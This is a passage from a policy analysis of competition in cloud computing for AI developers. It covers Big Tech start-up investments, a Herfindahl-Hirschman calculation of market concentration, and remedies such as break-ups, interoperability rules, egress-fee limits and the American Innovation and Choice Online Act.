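Kim and Widder also wrote that the three invest in over a hundred times more deals than the other four companies. This can't be true of the four combined. The three made just over half of their investments abroad, so they made fewer than 6,000 altogether. A hundredth of that is fewer than 60, and the other four made 80 deals abroad alone. Kim and Widder may have been comparing the three with the average of the four.

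Many of these investments were small. Google made 53% of its investments through accelerators, which are programmes that give very young companies money, advice and often cloud credits. Microsoft made 60% of its investments this way, and Amazon 26%. Accelerators are often a company's first outside investor, which probably explains why some of the deals had no other investor.

Kim and Widder argued that the investments, together with egress fees and minimum-spend contracts, lock start-ups into the investor's cloud. Their figures show that the three companies have many chances to do this, but not that it works. To test that, someone would have to follow the start-ups after their credits ran out and compare how often they changed providers with how often similar companies funded by other investors did. If the rates were equal, the investments would look more like marketing than lock-in.

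### Is the market concentrated?

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is the sum of squared market shares. Squaring gives large companies more weight. A market with one seller scores 10,000, and one with ten equal sellers scores 1,000. The worldwide cloud market scores about 1,360, based on the shares Haranas reported for the third quarter of 2026.

| Provider | Share | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|
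| Amazon | 26% | 676 |
| Microsoft | 19% | 361 |
| Google | 16% | 256 |
| Oracle and Alibaba | 4% each | 32 |
| SpaceX | 3% | 9 |
| Anthropic, CoreWeave and Salesforce | 2% each | 12 |
| Twelve others | About 1% each | 12 |
| **Total** | **90%** | **1,358** |

The missing 10% belongs to companies too small to add more than a few points. The total is well below 1,800, the US threshold for a highly concentrated market.

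The index also depends on which companies are counted. Without the seven Chinese providers, it rises to about 1,650. Excluding six more companies that mainly sell software or AI models, including Salesforce, OpenAI and Anthropic, raises it to about 1,970, which is above the threshold. None of these figures covers large clusters of AI chips alone, because Synergy doesn't report shares for them separately.

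A low score weakens the argument that the three companies face little competition for new customers. US courts rarely find monopoly power below a 50% market share, and no single provider comes near that. An anti-monopoly group that relies on the combined 61% share has to explain why three competing companies should count as one.

The index doesn't measure lock-in. If ten providers each had 10% of the market and switching cost every customer a year's cloud bill, the index would be only 1,000, but each provider could raise prices considerably before its existing customers found it worthwhile to leave. AELP's 2020 complaint about AWS concerned this kind of lock-in.

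US law leaves some room for that complaint. In a 1992 case about Kodak photocopiers, the Supreme Court held that competition for new buyers didn't automatically rule out market power over existing ones. Lower courts have since read the decision narrowly and are most receptive when a seller changes the terms after customers have committed. Microsoft's 2019 licensing changes might meet that test for customers who already relied on its software. A provider whose egress fees were public from the start would be harder to sue on these grounds.

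### Where else can AI developers go?

The three companies compete hard with each other. Google's cloud revenue doubled in the year to the third quarter of 2026, to $30.7 billion. Google added more revenue than Amazon did, although it started from less than half of Amazon's sales. This suggests that customers can choose between providers, though some of the growth comes from new spending rather than from customers who switched.

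Smaller providers are growing too. Companies outside the three sold about $65 billion of cloud services that quarter, up from about $40 billion a year earlier. Oracle's total cloud revenue rose 62%, to $11.6 billion. CoreWeave's cloud revenue grew from almost nothing in 2023 to well over $1 billion a quarter by late 2025, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Growth Rate Rises Again in Q3; Biggest Ever Sequential Increase*. A year later, CoreWeave had about 2% of the market.

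The partnerships also became less exclusive soon after the FTC published its study. Four days later, on 21 January 2025, Microsoft announced that it had given up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity. It kept a right of first refusal, so OpenAI had to offer Microsoft the business before going elsewhere. Microsoft gave up that right in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured and promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. A week later, OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon. It was also developing data centres with Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank.

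Anthropic already used Amazon and Google for computing. In November 2025, it promised to spend $30 billion on Azure and announced a $50 billion plan for its own data centres. By the third quarter of 2026, both developers had made Synergy's list of the 20 largest cloud providers.

So the largest developers can now make providers compete for their business, and no single provider can decide whether they get to build a model. It is less clear whether they can get computing power on independent terms. Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic as part of the same deal, which made it both Anthropic's third large supplier and its third investor with a competing AI business. OpenAI's freedom to use other providers also came with a very large promise to Microsoft.

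Start-ups have less to bargain with. They can't commit to spending $30 billion with a provider or build a data centre, and those that need a few hundred chips for a month are the kind of customer one provider said it was turning away in 2023. They can also use newer providers such as CoreWeave, but that option may not last. John Dinsdale, Synergy's chief analyst, told Haranas that many of the newcomers will find it very hard to make a profit and that he expects consolidation.

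## How would the proposed remedies work, and what speaks against them?

Policymakers could weaken the three companies' hold on AI compute by breaking them up, making it easier for customers to leave, or stopping providers from favouring their own products. AELP has called for all three across the technology industry, but the detailed plans for cloud computing come from other groups.

### Breaking up the companies

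AELP has asked for break-ups since its first year, when it proposed structural separation for Amazon. Harper (2025), in *Written Testimony of Morgan Harper*, told a Senate subcommittee on AELP's behalf that the largest technology companies "need to be broken up". Her opening list included Google, Meta, Apple and Amazon but not Microsoft, the second-largest cloud provider.

The Ending Platform Monopolies Act was the closest Congress came to such a law. It would have barred large platforms from owning businesses that sell through the platform or create a conflict of interest. Platformer's *The Big Tech antitrust bills get their hearing* noted that it could force Amazon to give up AWS. The House Judiciary Committee approved it 21 to 20 in June 2021, as part of a package of six bills. AELP said in *Economic Liberties’ Statement on the Bipartisan Passage of Big Tech Antitrust Bills* (2021) that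 breaking up the companies "now seems inevitable".

AELP supported the aim of the Ending Platform Monopolies Act, but its comments fell short of an endorsement. According to Politico's *House panel approves plan to help break up tech giants* (2021), AELP said nothing for three weeks about the bill package that included the act, while dozens of other groups supported the package. Sarah Miller then said that the bills left too much to agencies with a poor record and that courts might read them too narrowly. The full House never passed the act.

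A cloud break-up could take several forms. The Open Markets Institute's *Engineering the Cloud Commons* proposes that the large technology companies sell their cloud businesses, which would then operate independently under utility-style regulation. Policymakers could instead separate the business of renting out machines from the databases and other developer services that run on them. The AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* includes a third option, which is to keep cloud companies out of the market for AI models.

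In *How to Regulate the Cloud*, a Vanderbilt University paper, Ramzanali (2025) thinks separating machines from developer services is infeasible today because providers sell them together and the boundary is blurry. A customer who rents a managed database, for example, pays one company for the machine, the software and the upkeep. Ramzanali would let cloud providers keep both but put AI models, AI applications and other finished software under separate ownership. His acknowledgements thank Phillip Berenbroick, who co-wrote AELP's monthly digest the following July, but that doesn't make the plan an AELP proposal.

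Applied to Amazon, the three kinds of separation would probably work out as follows.

| Part of Amazon | Amazon sells its cloud business | Amazon splits machines from developer services | Cloud companies can't own AI models or developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Becomes independent | Becomes two companies | Stays with Amazon |
| Trainium chips | Go with AWS | Go with the machines | Stay with Amazon |
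| Bedrock, the model marketplace | Goes with AWS | Goes with developer services | Stays, but sells only other companies' models |
| Nova models | Could stay or go | Could stay or go | Amazon sells or closes them |
| Anthropic stake | Could stay or go | Could stay or go | Amazon sells it |

An independent AWS that kept the Nova models and Amazon's Anthropic shares would still have a reason to favour some AI developers over others. A spin-off would do more for retailers and streaming services that rent Amazon's computers while competing with its other businesses. A ban on cloud providers owning models would address AI developers' problem more directly.

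A ban would also need a rule for minority stakes. The 2026 version of the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, a bill on self-preferencing, generally treats 25% of a company's shares, profits or board seats as control. A separation law with the same definition might not cover Amazon's stake in Anthropic, depending on the stake's size and the rights attached to it. If AELP is right about quasi-mergers, lawmakers would have to lower that threshold or consider contracts as well as shares.

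Opponents of separation argue that it would destroy efficiencies. A company that designs chips, runs them and trains models on them can adjust each to suit the others. Contracts can replace some of this coordination, since Anthropic already uses chips designed by Amazon and Google without belonging to either. But it is hard to predict how much efficiency would be lost, and a mistaken separation would be difficult to reverse.

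Separation could also reduce investment in AI, because a ban would stop other developers from raising money from a cloud company, as Anthropic did from Amazon. Ramzanali replies that the separate companies might be worth more than the combined ones, because investors often value conglomerates at a discount and some customers hesitate to buy from a competitor. That would reassure Amazon's shareholders, but it leaves open who would fund start-ups in Amazon's place.

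Ramzanali's plan exempts companies that use their data centres only for themselves, and he acknowledges that this would leave Meta free to build models on its own machines. Worse, if Google had to choose between Gemini and renting out its AI chips, it might use the exemption to keep Gemini and stop renting the chips. Other developers would then have fewer places to rent computing power. The plan also sets no minimum size, so SpaceX, a much smaller cloud provider that owns xAI, would face the same choice as Amazon.

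None of these separations would directly reduce AWS's share of the cloud market or make it cheaper for its customers to leave.

### What judges have done with requests for break-ups

In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally kept a monopoly in internet search. AELP wanted a structural remedy and published a paper titled "Google Broke Internet Search. It's Time to Break Up Google." The Justice Department asked Mehta to make Google sell its Chrome browser. He refused in September 2025 because Google hadn't used its ownership of Chrome to break the law. Instead, he banned exclusive distribution contracts and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors. He also thought AI chatbots had begun to give Google serious competition.

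In a separate case, Judge Leonie Brinkema found in April 2025 that Google had illegally monopolised two markets for advertising technology. The Justice Department wanted Google to sell its advertising exchange, a stronger request because the exchange was part of the illegal conduct. But at closing arguments that November, Brinkema worried that an appeal could delay a sale, while rules on Google's behaviour could take effect sooner.

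Judges have long been cautious about break-ups. In 2000, a judge ordered Microsoft to split in two, but an appeals court threw out the order a year later and asked for clearer proof that Microsoft's illegal conduct had caused its dominance. A plaintiff who wanted to separate AWS from Amazon would first have to win a monopoly case about cloud computing, and then show that Amazon's ownership of AWS was part of the problem.

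The FTC's current case against Amazon is about online retail, so even a complete victory would not establish that Amazon has a cloud monopoly. *Is the FTC Trying to Break Up Amazon?*, an industry group's article published by the Disruptive Competition Project, reports that a judge ordered the FTC in April to list by 1 May every remedy it wanted. AELP (2026) expects the trial in spring 2027.

Congress can separate lines of business by law without first proving a violation, as it did with railways and coal mines in 1906 and with commercial banks and most securities business in 1933. Ramzanali and the Open Markets Institute rely on this tradition. Their proposals are therefore legally easier than a lawsuit, but they need votes that the 2021 package never got.

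### Making it easier to leave

AELP's web page on Amazon recommends interoperability, but AELP appears to have taken no separate position on the main bill that would require it, the ACCESS Act. Public Citizen's *58 Groups Urge Swift Passage of House Bills* describes the bill as letting users communicate across platforms and take their data with them when they leave one. Ramzanali thinks the House version would probably apply to cloud computing, because it covers data linked to business customers. A later Senate version covers data linked to a specific person, so it probably wouldn't.

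Three things would make a cloud customer more mobile:

- **Data portability** means that the customer can take its data out in a form another provider can use.
- **Common interfaces** let the same program work on different clouds without a rewrite.
- **Limits on egress fees** reduce the charge for moving the data.

Ramzanali gives the example of a life sciences company that keeps its data on AWS, analyses it with Azure's tools, trains its models on CoreWeave's cheaper chips and runs them on Google Cloud. That company would move data constantly, so portability alone wouldn't be enough. The Institute for Local Self-Reliance's *Comment Submitted in Response to the FTC’s Request for Information* (2023) reported that several AWS tools, including its data warehouse Redshift and its machine learning service SageMaker, worked only with Amazon's own storage. The institute, which campaigns for local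 and independent businesses, also complained that large providers build services on open-source interfaces and then alter those interfaces, so customers have to rewrite code to leave.

Egress fees have received more attention, partly because they look hard to justify. The Institute for Local Self-Reliance cited a Cloudflare analysis that put AWS's markup over the wholesale price of internet transmission at nearly 8,000% in the US and Europe. Cloudflare competes with AWS, and the wholesale price leaves out much of the cost of running a network. But providers charge nothing to bring data in, which suggests the fee for taking it out reflects more than cost.

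The three providers' waivers of data-transfer fees for departing customers have changed little because the fee was rarely the largest cost of leaving. Suppose a company has 500 terabytes of data on AWS and needs ten engineers for six months to adapt its software to another cloud. Moving the data costs $25,000 at 5 cents a gigabyte, and the engineers cost $1 million at $200,000 a year each. The waiver therefore cuts the cost of leaving by about 2%, and the company may also have to pay the balance of a minimum-spend contract.

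The EU Data Act goes further than the waivers. Its cloud rules have applied since 12 September 2025. A provider can require at most two months' notice from a customer who wants to leave, and then normally has 30 days to complete the move. Until 12 January 2027, providers can charge customers no more than the switch costs the provider, and after that they can charge nothing. Providers that rent out machines must help customers get comparable results on the new cloud, while sellers of developer platforms and software must offer open interfaces.

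Customers who use two clouds at once get less from the Data Act, since providers may still charge them the cost of moving data between the two. Google dropped that charge for EU and UK customers in September 2025. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed exempting some custom-made services under older contracts from parts of the Act's rules on switching providers.

Britain has moved more slowly. Its Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) finished a long investigation of the cloud market in July 2025. It found that AWS and Microsoft each had significant market power and 30–40% of UK spending on cloud infrastructure, and that fewer than 1% of customers switched provider each year. The CMA panel blamed egress fees, technical barriers and Microsoft's software licences. It recommended that the CMA consider giving AWS and Microsoft "strategic market status", which would let the regulator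 write rules for each company. Woollacott reported that the CMA was examining Microsoft's business software in 2026.

The EU rules apply to almost every provider, so smaller ones have to comply too. The British approach can target the companies and practices that cause the most trouble, but customers have to wait for a second investigation before anything changes. The EU's experience after January 2027 will be more informative for an American start-up, because it will show how many customers leave once switching is free.

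A common objection to interoperability is that it weakens security. Each connection between clouds gives attackers another way in, and a company with two providers has to configure and monitor both. But a company that can move its work can switch to another provider when one fails. Legislators can reduce the risk by letting providers refuse unsafe connections, though providers could then use security as an excuse to refuse safe ones.

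Common interfaces might also slow innovation if providers had to agree on a standard before releasing a new service. Ramzanali would have an agency decide periodically which products must work together, so it could exempt new ones until they mature. AI developers would gain less from common interfaces, because a standard way to access storage wouldn't make a program written for Nvidia's chips run on Amazon's.

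### Stopping providers from favouring their own products

AELP has endorsed the American Innovation and Choice Online Act (AICOA) more clearly than any other bill. When a Senate committee approved an earlier version in January 2022, AELP welcomed the vote in *Bipartisan Coalition of Senators Agree Big Tech is Too Powerful* and also called for legislation to break up the companies. That November, it signed a joint letter, published by the free-speech group Article 19 (2022), urging congressional leaders to pass AICOA and a bill on app stores.

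Senators Chuck Grassley and Amy Klobuchar introduced a new version of the *American Innovation and Choice Online Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) on 10 June 2026. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley, Klobuchar Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Lower Prices, Expand Consumer Choice* lists the Open Markets Institute and the Institute for Local Self-Reliance among the bill's supporters. AELP isn't on the list, but that doesn't mean it opposes the bill.

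If the new *American Innovation and Choice Online Act* applied to AWS, and AWS placed its own database above a competitor's in its marketplace, the government would have to show that AWS hadn't ranked them by a neutral standard that it applied to everyone. AWS could still win by proving that the ranking was more likely than not harmless to competition, but this would be difficult because the act counts any reasonable risk to competition that is more than trivial. For a general charge of self-preferencing, the government would have to prove harm to competition.

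AWS could also argue that its conduct was necessary for security, privacy, safety, fraud prevention or compliance with another law. It would have to meet a higher standard of proof, clear and convincing evidence, and show that no less harmful method was available. It would also need records from before or during the conduct that explained its purpose. A company that lost could owe between 1% and 10% of its total US revenue for the period of the violation, which would be at least $4 billion on revenue of $400 billion.

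The 2026 bill probably doesn't cover AWS. It applies to platforms whose owners have at least $175 billion in annual revenue and which reach 34% of American households or of people over 12, roughly 95 million people. Amazon's store easily meets that test, but few people use AWS directly. Earlier versions also covered platforms with 100,000 business users, a test much better suited to cloud providers.

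The bill could still affect the cloud indirectly, because it bans a covered platform from making access conditional on buying another product. The Institute for Local Self-Reliance described a 2020 deal in which Warner Media renewed its AWS contract in exchange for getting HBO Max on Amazon's Fire TV. The ban might cover a deal like that if Fire TV had enough users.

Investigators could detect some kinds of self-preferencing from outside Amazon by opening test accounts on AWS, searching for well-known independent products and recording what came up. According to one description cited by the Institute for Local Self-Reliance, AWS's main control panel listed about 150 products, all of them Amazon's, and searches there for independent products brought up compatible AWS versions instead.

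Investigators can also see prices. The institute reported that customers running the independent database MongoDB on AWS paid to copy data between Amazon's facilities, while users of Amazon's competing DocumentDB didn't. At an assumed 2 cents a gigabyte, a MongoDB customer copying 100 terabytes a month would pay $2,000 a month. Investigators would have to compare total bills before calling this discrimination, since Amazon might recover the same cost through DocumentDB's price.

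Misuse of data is much harder to detect. If an Amazon team studied how customers used a competitor's software and copied it, or if AWS gave scarce AI chips to Anthropic before an unrelated start-up, the evidence would be in access logs and internal messages. Ramzanali would require providers to publish their policies on pricing, refusals of service and priority for scarce resources. Investigators could compare those policies with what customers actually received.

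Ramzanali would also ban minimum-spend discounts and cloud credits. The ban would be easy to enforce but could hurt some of the customers it is meant to help. Start-ups would lose free computing, and providers without long-term commitments might build fewer data centres. He is concerned that smaller clouds can't afford comparable credits. Limiting the size of the credits or their exclusivity conditions would address much of this concern without removing the discount.

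The main objection to AICOA is that it would discourage useful integration. In the International Center for Law & Economics' *ICLE’s Manne* (2026), Geoffrey Manne called the bill "product design by litigation threat" and pointed out that the new version drops a defence for changes that maintain or improve a platform's core functions. AWS could still argue that an integrated product did not harm competition. But almost any successful improvement takes some business from competitors, so a cautious company might hold back some improvements. ITIF's *Coalition Letter Opposing the American Innovation and Choice Online Act* (2026) makes a similar argument and adds that comparable European rules have harmed innovation and businesses of all sizes.

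Enforcement would be expensive too. AWS listed 356 products in May 2025, Microsoft more than 300 and Google more than 150, and an agency would need engineers who understood how these products worked together. AI Now prefers simple bans that apply in advance, which would leave less to argue about in court. In 2021, AELP welcomed a bill to give antitrust agencies more money, but Miller's complaint that Congress was trusting the agencies with too much also applies here.
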